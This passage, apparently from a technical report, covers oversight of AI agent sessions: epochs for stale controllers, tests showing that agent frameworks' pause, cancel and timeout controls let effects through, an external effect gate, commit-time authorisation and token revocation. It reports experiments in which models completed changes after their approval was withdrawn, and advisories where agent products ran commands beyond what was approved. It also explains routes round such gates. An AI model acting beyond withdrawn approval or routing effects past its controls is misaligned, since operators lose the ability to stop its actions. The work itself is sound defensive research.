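The first two percentages are high largely because every run included delayed requests from the old worker. They show what happens once such a request arrives, but give little indication of how often one does. The third is more informative. It comes from runs in which the session moved from one worker to another and later came back to the first. The old program on the first worker then had the same name as the new one, and 25.5 per cent of those runs broke single ownership. In a working version built on a real Redis store, the rate was 20.2 per cent when workers were identified by name alone and zero with the epoch. An agent session can return to an earlier client in the same way, for example when a user moves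 from laptop to phone and back while an old command is still waiting on the laptop.

The operators also tested lost replies by breaking the connection just after a takeover had committed. In all 10,000 cases, the retry returned the existing epoch without creating another. In production on 10 June 2026, the service completed 9,927 session moves with no observed case of two owners, by the operators' own count. Their safety argument assumes that the store always returns the latest record and that no text can reach a worker by any other route.

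### When the stale party gives the orders

Jarmak's rule and DHSched's per-item check both stop a stale worker, by refusing its changes or withholding its input. A stale controller sends instructions to the worker, so a check that stops stale workers can miss it completely.

Suppose an agent runtime checks epochs only when the agent calls a tool. A's "deploy" enters the conversation, and the agent calls the deployment tool. The check passes because the right process is running the agent and the call carries the session's current epoch, 8. Nothing in the call shows who asked for it. The runtime therefore has to check the controller's epoch before the command becomes part of the text the model reads. After that, the runtime can't separate A's influence from B's, because one instruction can shape many later actions. A check at the tool call is still useful for other reasons, but it can't replace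 the earlier check.

DHSched fences some orders. If a dispatcher's instruction to move a session is delayed and another dispatcher moves the session first, the delayed instruction fails as stale. In simulations without that protection for recovery jobs, an old job put a superseded owner back in charge in 6.8 per cent of runs when one job in ten was late, and in 34.9 per cent when half were. The guarantee covers which worker receives the text, but not whether the person who supplied it was still entitled to do so.

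A runtime for agents probably needs two counters, one that changes when a different controller takes over and one that changes when the session moves to a different process or server. If a single counter did both jobs, a server crash and restart would raise it from 8 to 9, and the runtime would reject controller B's next command as stale although nobody had replaced B.

When a worker in DHSched fails the check, the system shuts down the worker's program. When a controller fails it, however, a person may still want the refused command carried out. The client should therefore show that the session has moved to B, keep the text of the command, and let the user decide what to do with it.

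Stop orders may deserve an exception, because someone who sees the agent going wrong in an old window would not want to take over before stopping it. A runtime could accept a stop order from any client whose user is allowed to stop the session, whatever epoch the order carries. A stop order typed last night and delivered this morning would then interrupt B's work, but many designers would accept that risk because an interruption is usually easier to repair than an unwanted deployment.

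### Why an epoch is not a credential

Anyone who knows that the session was in epoch 7 can guess that the next is 8, and some systems disclose the number. Chen and colleagues recommend that a gNMI device include the highest stored number in the error message it returns to a stale client, to help with debugging. The client then knows what number it has to exceed. This is harmless as long as knowing the number confers no rights, so the runtime must separately establish who is calling and whether they are allowed to take over.

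An OpenFlow switch and controller can authenticate each other with certificates when they connect, without using generation_id. But authorisation after that is coarse. Any controller in the equal or read-only role may make itself master if its generation_id is current, and the controllers must agree among themselves on who should do so. Chubby is a little stricter, because a client needs write permission on a file to take its lock in any mode. This prevents a client with only read permission from blocking a writer.

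In an agent session, where A and B share the user's login, the runtime can give each client its own secret when that client takes over, then require both the secret and the epoch with every command. The runtime also needs a rule about who may displace whom. A team might let any project member take over from any other, but a scheduler that only starts the nightly run should not displace a person. The agent should not be able to appoint its own controller, since it could then choose one that approves everything.

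Two legitimate controllers can still defeat the purpose of epochs. Suppose A's client handles a STALE error the way well-written network software handles most errors, by recovering and retrying. It requests a takeover, and the runtime grants it because A belongs to the same user. The session is now in epoch 9. A's client resends "deploy" marked 9, and the runtime accepts it. Every step was allowed, but the agent deploys the code that the user had told it to fix first. If B's client handles the error the same way, it then takes over with epoch 10, A's client takes over with 11, and this can continue until someone closes one of the clients.

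The same contest could arise in network software. In the open-source network controller ONOS, *Improve scalability of P4Runtime subsystem* includes a function that sends a switch a new election ID guaranteed to be the highest among all clients. Two programs with such a function could keep topping each other's IDs indefinitely, so the function is safe only if something else decides which program may call it.

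For agent sessions, a person should usually make that decision. A client that receives STALE should stop and wait for the user, as Claude Code's displaced terminal does. It should never attach a new epoch to an old queue without asking. The runtime can also require a short minimum period between takeovers. This slows down two programs that keep taking over from each other, but it would delay an emergency takeover by the same amount.

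P4Runtime and gNMI allow several controller roles on one network device, with a separate election for each. A session could likewise keep one epoch for the user who steers the agent and another for the scheduler that starts its nightly run, so that neither displaces the other. However, roles on a network device can control different parts of its configuration, while the user and the scheduler share the agent's only conversation. If the user told the agent to fix the latest build before deploying it, and the nightly prompt told it to deploy that build, the runtime would accept both commands because each carries a current epoch.

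## Cancel, pause and timeout: why the check belongs where effects happen

The epoch check stops a replaced controller from giving new orders, but it doesn't stop an order the runtime has already accepted. Suppose this time the laptop's connection holds, and controller A sends "deploy" at 18:00, in epoch 7, while A is still in charge. The agent calls a deployment tool, which spends ten minutes building the software and then publishes it. At 18:04 the user takes over from controller B, which starts epoch 8, and finds the fault in the code. The runtime now refuses anything A sends, but the deployment needs no further orders from A, so the tool publishes the faulty build at 18:10.

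B's user can ask the tool to stop. Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, offer some way to cancel a run, pause it for approval or set a time limit. None of these necessarily prevents the publication at 18:10. Checking whether each effect is still allowed, just before it happens, is more reliable.

### What a cancellation promises

Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A tool server can answer a slow request with a task, and the client uses the task's ID to check progress. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a client's request to cancel a task, but not to stop the work. The task's status may stay "working" after the acknowledgement, and may still end as "completed" if the work finishes first.

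The client may also delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it requests cancellation, and it need not check the status again. B's client could therefore follow the rules, receive an acknowledgement at 18:04, and have no record of the task that publishes the build at 18:10. Even a final status of "cancelled" only means the request ended before completion, so a tool that was sending five emails might have sent three.

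In an earlier, experimental version of tasks, a client could read "cancelled" while the tool was still running. The Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams* states that the receiver should try to stop the work but must change the status to "cancelled".

Leaving the decision to the server is reasonable, because stopping a database change halfway can do more damage than finishing it. But the person who pressed the button then needs another way to prevent the effect.

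### Six frameworks and four expectations

A framework could still give firmer guarantees than the protocol requires. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether six of them do. Khan wrote down what an operator would expect of each control:

- **Pause:** no effect that the approval is meant to cover happens between the pause and the person's decision.
- **Reject:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
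- **Resume:** each effect happens at most once, even if the run stops and continues.
- **Cancel or timeout:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further effect happens.

The tests used no language model. Each was a very small program that exercised one control and simulated effects by writing entries to a log. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each program, so judging the result only required checking whether an entry appeared when it shouldn't have. Leaving out the model also made the results repeatable, and every verdict was the same in at least three separate environments.

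| Framework | Effect during the approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
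| CrewAI | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes, with the caller kept waiting |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the pause test, one branch of the program asked a person for approval while a parallel branch performed an effect. All five frameworks that can ask before a tool runs suspended only the branch that asked. The other branch completed its effect within the same step that raised the pause, before the framework returned control to anyone who could answer, so even an immediate rejection would have come too late. CrewAI has no such pause, since it asks for feedback only after the tool has run.

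After an approval, both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted step from the beginning, which repeats any effect the step had before the pause. The three other frameworks Khan tested on this point keep the finished work and continue from there.

Whether cancellation worked depended on how the developer had written the tool. Asynchronous Python tools, which a framework can interrupt wherever they wait, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. When the same operation ran in a worker thread, which Python cannot interrupt from outside, it took effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code kept running after cancellation, so LangGraph.js failed without any threads.

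The frameworks differed most on time limits. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and effects still happened after it expired. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the overdue work had finished. OpenAI's SDK doesn't let developers set a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so they discover the restriction while writing the program.

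No framework formally promises all of this. Khan infers the expectations from the names of the controls, the documentation and practitioners' advice. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole graph pauses. An operator who clicks "reject" after the effect has happened is too late to prevent it, even if, as a maintainer could argue, parallel branches are supposed to be independent.

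### How often the gap opens

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph to check whether the pause failure occurred beyond a few hand-made programs. Each workflow had three to eight steps, one approval request and one to three effects. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds and starts everything that is ready in a round together. All 577 effects due in the same round as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later rounds ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path.

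This gives developers a fairly simple defence, which is to put the approval before the effect rather than alongside it. This is harder when a model chooses the tool calls, because it may request several at once. Khan therefore tested four models on three tasks, 300 runs each, using LangGraph.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
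| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

That makes 215 of 1,200 runs. The test program put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, and an effect escaped in every run where the model requested that action together with a harmless lookup. The figure therefore mainly measures how often models make such combined requests, and Khan picked the three tasks because they provoke these requests. Across all ten tasks, GPT-4o made a combined request in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent.

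The problem was much rarer on ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that other researchers wrote. In those turns, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches containing an action that would need approval, none of which also contained a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more changes, while none of Claude's did.

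Whether a model issues actions together seems to depend on the task. Khan wrote five jobs that each required two independent actions, such as deploying code and notifying the team, and GPT-4o issued both actions together in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not unusual. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes, although a model may make them in separate turns.

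Khan also collected 13 public reports of failed pauses, repeated effects and failed cancellations. None describes an effect that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that users may not notice when this happens. That is plausible, but we still don't know how often it happens in real use.

The framework results are stronger evidence than the live runs because anyone can rerun the small programs, but they apply only to the versions Khan tested. The live runs come from a single-author preprint, used tasks its author wrote and canned tool replies, and included models well behind the best of 2026.

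### A sturdier engine does not supply the missing check

One possible answer is to build agents on a durable-execution engine, which logs each completed operation so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind, and it passed the resume test. When Khan shut down a worker and had a new one replay the history, the effect still happened only once, because the engine took the result from its log.

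Temporal did not stop the other effects. A parallel operation completed while the workflow was waiting for approval, and another completed after its time limit. Cancellation worked only for operations that send regular heartbeats, the messages through which Temporal delivers cancellations to running code. Without heartbeats, the effect still happened after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour and does not suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others, so Khan does not count these results as violations of Temporal's guarantees. The results show that a reliable record of completed work is not enough to stop work in progress.

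### An effect gate, step by step

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that approves or blocks each effect. A tool may contact the outside world only after SoundGate has released the effect. In the deployment example, the tool would still build the software for ten minutes, but at 18:10 it would have to submit the publication to SoundGate.

Each submission specifies the run, a key for the effect (such as "publish build 214"), and whether a person must approve the effect. The gate then does the following, in simplified form.

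```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run in cancelled:             return REFUSED
    if (run, key) in released:       return REFUSED
    if (run, key) in rejected:       return REFUSED
    if (run, key) in held:           return HELD
    if needs_approval:
        add (run, key) to held
        return HELD
    add (run, key) to released
    return RELEASE

decide(run, key, approved):
    if run in cancelled:             return REFUSED
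    if (run, key) not in held:       return REFUSED
    remove (run, key) from held
    if approved:
        add (run, key) to released
        return RELEASE
    add (run, key) to rejected
    return REFUSED

cancel(run):
    add run to cancelled
    remove all effects of run from held
```

A hold suspends only the submitted effect, so other branches can keep reading and calculating. If the person approves the effect, the gate releases it once. If the person rejects it, the gate refuses it and every later attempt with the same key. Each decision must carry a code that only the holder of a secret can produce, so an agent without the secret cannot approve its own request.

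Cancelling a run makes the gate refuse anything its tool submits afterwards. The tool may keep computing, perhaps in a thread that nobody can interrupt, but the stop doesn't depend on its cooperation. If B's user cancels A's run at 18:04, the gate refuses the publication at 18:10.

The order of the checks matters. An early version released a held effect if the tool submitted it again and marked it as needing no approval. Khan's randomised tests found this bug, and the line for effects already on hold fixes it.

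The key must stay the same when a framework repeats an effect and change when the effect is new. If each attempt gets a fresh key, the gate can't detect the repeat. If two different payments share a key, the gate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but visible.

SoundGate identifies runs but not controllers, so a takeover alone does not change its decisions. If controller B replaces controller A but the run keeps the same identifier, the gate still releases A's deployment. An agent runtime could give each turn its own run identifier and record which controller's command started it. At takeover, the runtime would show B's user what A had started and cancel whatever the user did not want to keep.

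Khan connected the gate to all six frameworks, and in each one it blocked every failure on the controls that framework had failed. No effect escaped in the 1,200 live test runs that went through the gate. Khan wrote both the gate and the tests, so an independent trial would be useful.

### Why the framework's own scheduler is not enough

Khan argues that the pause failure follows from how these frameworks schedule work. He considers a step with an approval request on one branch and an effect on a parallel branch. The argument assumes that parallel branches can complete their effects independently, that an approval request suspends only its own branch, and that nobody can answer the request until the step has returned control to the caller.

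A framework can't combine parallel effects, a true pause, and enforcement by the step's own schedule. If nothing makes an effect wait for the decision, it can happen during the pause. If the step's own schedule makes it wait, branches with effects no longer run in parallel. The only other option is an effect gate, a component outside that schedule that holds the effect until the decision.

The assumption about parallel branches is easy to avoid. An agent that makes one tool call at a time has no second branch, and τ-bench's agent program ensures this by dropping all but the first call in each turn. A framework could also run reads in parallel and make only the changes one at a time. Models on ordinary tasks mostly work that way already, so this would probably have little downside, and for many agents it looks like a good way to get a reliable pause. It would not help B's user at 18:04, though,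 because a single tool call can already be under way when the cancellation arrives.

The assumption about approvals describes the frameworks Khan tested, but someone could design one that accepts an answer while the step is still running. The effect and the answer would then race, and a quick effect would still happen first. A framework might also return control before a slow branch has finished, in which case the branch's effect could happen after the decision by luck. In the proof, Khan treats an effect before the decision as certain when nothing fixes the order of the two, but the assumptions only make it possible. The conclusion still holds, because a pause that works only by luck is unreliable.

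The argument doesn't require the gate to be a separate program. Khan accepts that a framework could build it in, as long as no effect can happen unless the gate allows it. The reasons for using an external gate are practical. One gate can serve several frameworks, and it doesn't depend on each framework fixing its scheduler and keeping it fixed.

### What the gate costs

SoundGate takes about 290 nanoseconds to decide on a release. Sending the request from a Python program on the same machine and reading the reply takes about 53 microseconds, roughly 0.03 per cent of the time taken by a 200-millisecond payment.

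Like the epoch counter, the gate's list of cancellations must survive a crash, so a real deployment should write each decision to disk before replying. Writing to disk raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds on Khan's workstation. With 128 clients at once, the gate still handled about 12,000 decisions per second, far more than one agent session needs. Copying each decision to other machines adds network delay, and a typical decision took 21.5 milliseconds with a simulated round trip of 10 milliseconds between machines.

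Khan also ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks with and without the gate, approving every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in tasks that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Eight tasks had different outcomes with and without the gate, but in three of those the agent succeeded only with the gate, so Khan attributes the differences to the models' randomness. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success. The test also left out the largest delay in practice, the time an agent spends waiting for a person.

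If the gate is down, tools must treat the lack of a response as a refusal. An outage then stops all effects, including harmless ones, and a team that can't tolerate this will be tempted to add a bypass.

### What can bypass the gate

A gate controls only the effects that pass through it. If a developer forgets to route one tool through the gate, a cancelled run can still act through that tool. Complete mediation is the condition that no effect can happen without passing through a gate. It is a standard requirement for any component that enforces access rules, and all of SoundGate's guarantees depend on it.

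Each tool needs only a short wrapper that submits the effect and waits for a release. Khan's version has 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. Finding every tool that needs the wrapper is harder. Khan supplies a program that searches the source code for direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls that the software assembles while running and calls inside other people's libraries. A coding agent with command-line access is even harder to cover, because one command can start a program that does almost anything.

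The operating system can close many of these routes, and Khan tested four ways of doing so on Linux.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network namespace | All network traffic except to the gate | Files and communication within the machine |
| eBPF rules in the kernel | Connections and messages to any address but the gate's | Files and communication within the machine |
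| seccomp filter | Writing files, local sockets and shared memory | Whatever the filter permits |
| Landlock | Writing outside the tool's own folder | Writing inside it, and reading |

In Khan's test of the seccomp filter, an unwrapped tool got out through all three local channels without the filter and through none with it. Confinement also makes it easier to notice when someone has forgotten to wrap a tool, because the tool fails the first time it tries to reach the outside world and somebody has to fix it. An unconfined tool would work normally, and nobody would notice the gap.

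The operating system can restrict where a process connects and what it writes, but it can't check whether a request has been approved. The kernel treats a permitted connection the same way whether it carries a cancelled payment or an approved one. A firewall can therefore force tools to use the gate, but can't replace it. The kernel's rules also apply only to its own machine, so confining a tool doesn't stop a job that the tool has already handed to a deployment service elsewhere.

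If a confined tool can reach only the gate, something on the gate's side must contact the payment company after the gate releases a request. Khan's confined tests record that the gate released the request, but a working payment tool would also need a proxy there to make the call. That proxy is a better place for the check because it can hold the payment credential and keep it away from the agent.

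### Checking at the moment of the change

A gap remains even when every effect passes through the gate. Suppose the gate releases the publication at 18:10:00, the tool pauses for two seconds, and B's user cancels the run at 18:10:01. The tool then publishes at 18:10:02 with a valid release. The same problem arose with the laptop that checked its lease and then went to sleep. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an effect it has already released.

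The gap closes if the check and the change are one indivisible operation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorisation. The component that makes the effect permanent must find, at that moment, at least one complete and current justification for that exact effect. A justification has five parts:

- a live grant, such as an approval that nobody has withdrawn
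- current premises, meaning the facts on which the approval relied
- completed dependencies, such as a test run that had to finish first
- a match between the request and what the approver agreed to
- an eligible path, meaning that nobody has cancelled or superseded the branch of work that produced the request

If the deployment service applied this rule, it would refuse the publication at 18:10:02, because B's user had cancelled the path a second earlier. A takeover can also count as a cancellation if the path includes the session's epoch.

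All five parts must belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone grants approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, so a service that checks these two facts separately accepts the change, although no live approval covers version 8. To prevent this, every claim must identify the justification it belongs to, so that the service can reject a mix of claims from different justifications.

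Mismatches between an approval and the resulting action also occur in products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for such flaws, since corrected, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval dialog had not shown. In the other five, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had rewritten it after the approval. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't indicate how common the problem is in other products.

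When one database holds both the permission and the thing to be changed, a single transaction can check the permission and make the change. If they belong to different services, the approval service may withdraw the permission just after the ticket service checks it. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact effect. The approval service issues the reservation, and the ticket service uses it up in the same transaction as the change. In a test with the two services apart, each combination below gave the same result in all 15 runs.

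| What happened to the approval | Ticket service checks only the ticket's version | Client asks about the approval again before writing | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Writes | Writes | Writes |
| Withdrawn before the check | Writes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Withdrawn after the check | Writes | Writes | Refuses |

In the bottom row, the withdrawal came after a successful check but before the approval service had issued the reservation. If the withdrawal comes after the reservation is issued, the reservation remains valid until it expires, so the withdrawal may not stop a change immediately. With a ten-second reservation and clocks that may each be half a second off, a change could happen up to 11 seconds after the service issued the reservation. Shorter reservations reduce this delay but may expire before they can be used. In one test with 16 workers on one cloud machine, 95.5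 per cent of reservations lasting 100 milliseconds succeeded, compared with nearly all of those lasting 300 milliseconds.

Telling the agent that its permission has gone helps, but doesn't replace the check, because a permission can always lapse after the last message the agent reads. Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval, or changed a fact the approval relied on, in the middle of 36 task runs per model. The instructions allowed a change only with valid approval. Without notice of the withdrawal or changed fact, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still did so in 15 runs, mostly because it had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

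An agent's work can still be useful when a service refuses its final action. In another experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and were about to publish to production when the release owner silently withdrew the approval. A service that checked only the state of the code repository published all 12 fixes from the three strongest models. When the service checked the approval as part of the write, it published none of them to production. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a separate test environment where it had approval, as its instructions allowed. In the other run, it stopped.

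The checking program added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step compared with a simpler direct check, and the whole operation took about 50 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro also gave a machine-checked proof that the rule holds in a model of the system, provided that no write bypasses the final check and the policy lists every fact that matters. For example, a policy that omits the test results will let through a deployment that failed its tests. Like Khan, Santos-Grueiro is a sole author who tested a system of their own design.

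The rule also requires a receiving service that can make its change conditional. A company can add such a check to its own deployment service, but not to a bank's payment system. If the bank accepts neither a reservation nor a condition, the last check happens in the gate or its proxy, leaving a short gap before the payment. After a cancellation, the runtime must therefore assume that any payment the gate had already released may have gone through, until the bank confirms otherwise.

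## Withdrawing credentials: how long a revoked session can still act

An effect gate can refuse a deployment only if the request passes through it. Many sessions also hold credentials that outside services accept directly. If a session has a token for the deployment service, its tools can bypass the gate, so stopping the session also requires withdrawing the token.

Suppose the session obtains a 15-minute deployment token at 18:00 and starts a build. At 18:04 an operator withdraws the session's permission to deploy. The build finishes at 18:10, and the tool presents the token to the deployment service. Whether the service accepts it depends on how the system withdraws permissions.

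### Five ways to withdraw a permission

If the system relies on expiry alone, the operator tells the issuer, the server that hands out tokens, not to renew the session's token. The existing token still works until 18:15, so the tool publishes the build at 18:10. If tokens lasted five minutes, the tool would have needed a new one before 18:10, and the issuer would have refused the request.

A revocation list can end a credential before it expires. Servers prove their identity with certificates signed by a certificate authority. As APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains, the authority revokes a certificate by adding an entry to a signed list, and the certificate itself doesn't change. The entry is the only record that nobody should use the certificate, so a service that doesn't read the list will find nothing wrong. The authority could later reverse the revocation by deleting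 the entry, but some services may already have rejected the certificate permanently. An operator who wants to restore access should therefore issue a new credential.

A service can also check each credential with the issuer when a request arrives. This online check would stop the 18:10 publication, because the operator changed the issuer's record at 18:04. The check adds a message to every request, and a service that stores the issuer's answers to save time may keep using an outdated answer after the withdrawal.

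Another method keeps the credential away from the session. The session sends its requests to an intermediary, which holds the credential and forwards them. To withdraw permission, the operator stops the intermediary from forwarding requests. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when David Redell proposed revocable capabilities for operating systems. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. The proxy that holds a payment credential on the gate's side works the same way. This method gives no protection if the agent can find the real credential in a configuration file.

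Finally, a permission can have a version number, called an epoch. Each token carries the number that was current when the issuer created it, and services refuse tokens with older numbers. If the operator raises the number from 7 to 8, every token marked 7 becomes invalid, even if nobody has a list of them. This is useful when a session has collected many tokens over several days.

| Method | Who must receive the withdrawal | What happens if it doesn't arrive |
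|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The issuer | The issuer keeps renewing the token |
| Revocation list | Every service that accepts the credential | The service relies on an old list, or refuses credentials it can't check |
| Online check | The issuer, which each service then asks | The issuer keeps confirming the credential; a service that can't reach the issuer must refuse or guess |
| Intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary keeps forwarding requests |
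| Epoch | Every service that checks the number | A service with the old number accepts old tokens |

An existing token still expires on time when a service loses contact with the issuer, so expiry is a useful backup for the other methods.

### What OAuth revocation guarantees

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. An authorization server issues an access token, which the program presents to services, and often a longer-lived refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens. A companion standard, RFC 7009, defines how a program asks the server to revoke either kind. It requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

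A successful revocation request makes the token invalid at the authorization server, but some services may still accept it. Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, points out that RFC 7009 allows for a delay during which some servers have received the change and others haven't. The authorization server returns HTTP status 200 when it processes the request without an error, even if the token never existed, so a client can't treat that response as proof that anything has stopped.

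Services that check tokens locally can miss a revocation. In *Am I revoking my access tokens correctly?*, a thread on the developer forum of the identity company Okta, a developer asks whether a revoked token should still open a protected service. The reply says that a service cannot detect the revocation if it only checks the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scopes locally. It would have to query the authorization server, which the reply says may be the best approach for highly sensitive applications. The reply also suggests access tokens that last only five minutes, which may make revocation unnecessary.

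The effect of revocation also depends on which token the operator revokes. According to the documentation for Curity's OAuth server, revoking an access token cancels only that token, while revoking the active refresh token ends the whole delegation and cancels every access token issued from it. However, the server normally issues a new refresh token at each refresh and deactivates the old one, so revoking the old one has no effect. A runtime that had saved the old token could therefore get a success response when revoking it while the session kept refreshing. Other servers may behave differently, because RFC 7009 recommends, but does not require, that revoking a refresh token also invalidate the related access tokens.

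An operator may not have copies of all the tokens it needs to revoke. The IETF draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (February 2026) defines a single request that names a user or other subject and covers all of that subject's tokens. According to the draft, the request "starts the process" of revoking them, so the operator still has to find out when revocation is complete.

Lane's article responds to Michał Piszczek's essay *Token Revocation Is Not an Endpoint*, which separates four jobs that people tend to combine when they say a token "is revoked": deciding to withdraw the authority, distributing that decision, enforcing it in each service, and dealing with work already under way. The first can succeed while the other three fail. In the deployment example, the issuer may record the revocation at 18:04 while a server in another region still uses a stored answer, an open connection keeps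 carrying commands, or a background job finishes an export.

### Counting the actions that still get through

The harm from a delay depends on how much the session can do before it ends. Piszczek's formula, as Lane reports it, multiplies the delay by the rate of action:

exposure = T × r

Here T is the time from the decision to revoke until the last route covered by the policy refuses the session, and r is the number of actions services accept per second. A project description on GitLab also credits Piszczek with coining "revocation exposure", but uses the term for the time window alone. His full formula has a third factor, the average irreversible impact of an action. He advises leaving this factor out if nobody can estimate it honestly, in which case the formula gives the number of actions at risk.

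| Delay | At 1 action per second | At 100 actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, revoked just after issue | 900 | 90,000 |
| 35-second cache of permissions | 35 | 3,500 |

These figures are worst cases. If the operator revokes the token halfway through its life, the figures for the token fall to 450 and 45,000. A single agent that waits for a model between tool calls will rarely reach 100 actions a second, but a hundred subagents sharing one token could if each made one call per second.

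Lowering the rate at which a session can act helps as much as shortening the delay before revocation takes effect. If the deployment service allows each session one deployment per hour, a revoked 15-minute token permits at most one more deployment, however fast the agent works. That deployment could still be the faulty build, so a rate limit is more useful against many small actions than against a single serious one.

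The formula can overstate the count, because the slowest route determines T. Suppose a session makes 99 actions a second through a gateway that stops accepting the token after 5 seconds, and one action a second through a regional server that accepts it for the full 900 seconds. The formula gives 90,000 actions, but counting each route separately gives 99 × 5 + 1 × 900, or 1,395. Of these, 900 go through the regional server. If that server handles payments, the quick cutoff at the gateway offers little reassurance. Piszczek similarly calls 99 per cent coverage a failure if the missing one per cent is the payments interface.

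A team can measure T with a test that Piszczek proposes. The team issues a credential, uses it on every route, revokes it and keeps sending requests until every route rejects them. It then repeats the test with delayed notifications, restarted services and clocks that are out of sync. The team should report the slowest results as well as the typical ones, since an attacker needs only one route that still accepts the credential.

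### Short grants and heartbeats

Short-lived tokens reduce exposure, but a session that runs for days needs permission for much longer than five minutes. One solution combines a standing permission for the whole job with a short grant for each task. An agent that writes a report every night might have a year-long standing permission and receive a ten-minute grant for each run. If the operator withdraws the standing permission, the issuer refuses the next grant, and the current one expires within ten minutes.

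Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a standing delegation of this kind for agents that work periodically. Their framework, AgentBound, puts an enforcement service between the agent and the sites where it acts. Before each action, the service checks that the agent's delegation token is fresh. It also fetches the owner's current rules and a contract that describes the action's effects at that site and whether they are reversible. The strictest verdict applies, and a person's approval can't authorize an action that the delegation no longer permits.

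Checking before every action lets a withdrawal take effect at the next action rather than when the job ends. As with any effect gate, every action must pass through the service, and Kaul and colleagues assume that it evaluates each action before the action is sent to an outside system.

A credential can also depend on a heartbeat, a short signed message confirming that the permission still stands. A service might refuse the credential if the latest heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. The issuer revokes the credential by stopping the heartbeats, so a network failure can't block the revocation. At one action per second, the session can take at most about 30 more actions after the last heartbeat.

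As with a lease, a network failure can end a session's access in the middle of legitimate work. If the runtime sends heartbeats automatically while the session's process is alive, a session that should have lost its access will keep it. The issuer therefore has to check that the session still has permission before sending each heartbeat.

### Authority epochs and individual approvals

A permission can lapse without an operator deciding to withdraw it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justifies it. For example, a team may test a trading agent under certain assumptions about the market and then let it trade unsupervised. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the tests no longer support that permission. The system can then reduce the agent's limits, require a person to approve its trades, or restrict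 it to recommendations. It can expand the agent's authority again when new evidence supports this, but never beyond the ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for.

The system records these changes with an authority epoch, a number that goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes, whether it grows or shrinks. In one example, the system approves an order in epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, it is refused because it carries epoch 41, even though nobody has edited the policy. The system must authorise the order again from the beginning, even if it would fit within the new limit.

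The takeover epoch concerns who may command the session, and the authority epoch concerns what the agent may do. If a runtime used one number for both, it would refuse controller B's next command whenever the agent's trading limit changed.

An unchanged authority epoch doesn't prove that a particular approval still holds. Suppose a session may deploy any build that the release owner has approved. The owner approves build 214 at 18:00 and withdraws the approval at 18:04. The session may still deploy approved builds, so its epoch stays the same. A deployment service that compares only epochs would accept build 214 at 18:10.

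The framework therefore has an optional second number, the authorization-basis version, which can cover conditions that apply to one action, such as an approval or the state of the file it would change. If an action needs this number, the enforcement point allows it only if both numbers are current. Raising the epoch whenever anyone withdrew an approval would be simpler and would also stop build 214, but the system would then refuse everything else in the queue, including actions unrelated to the build.

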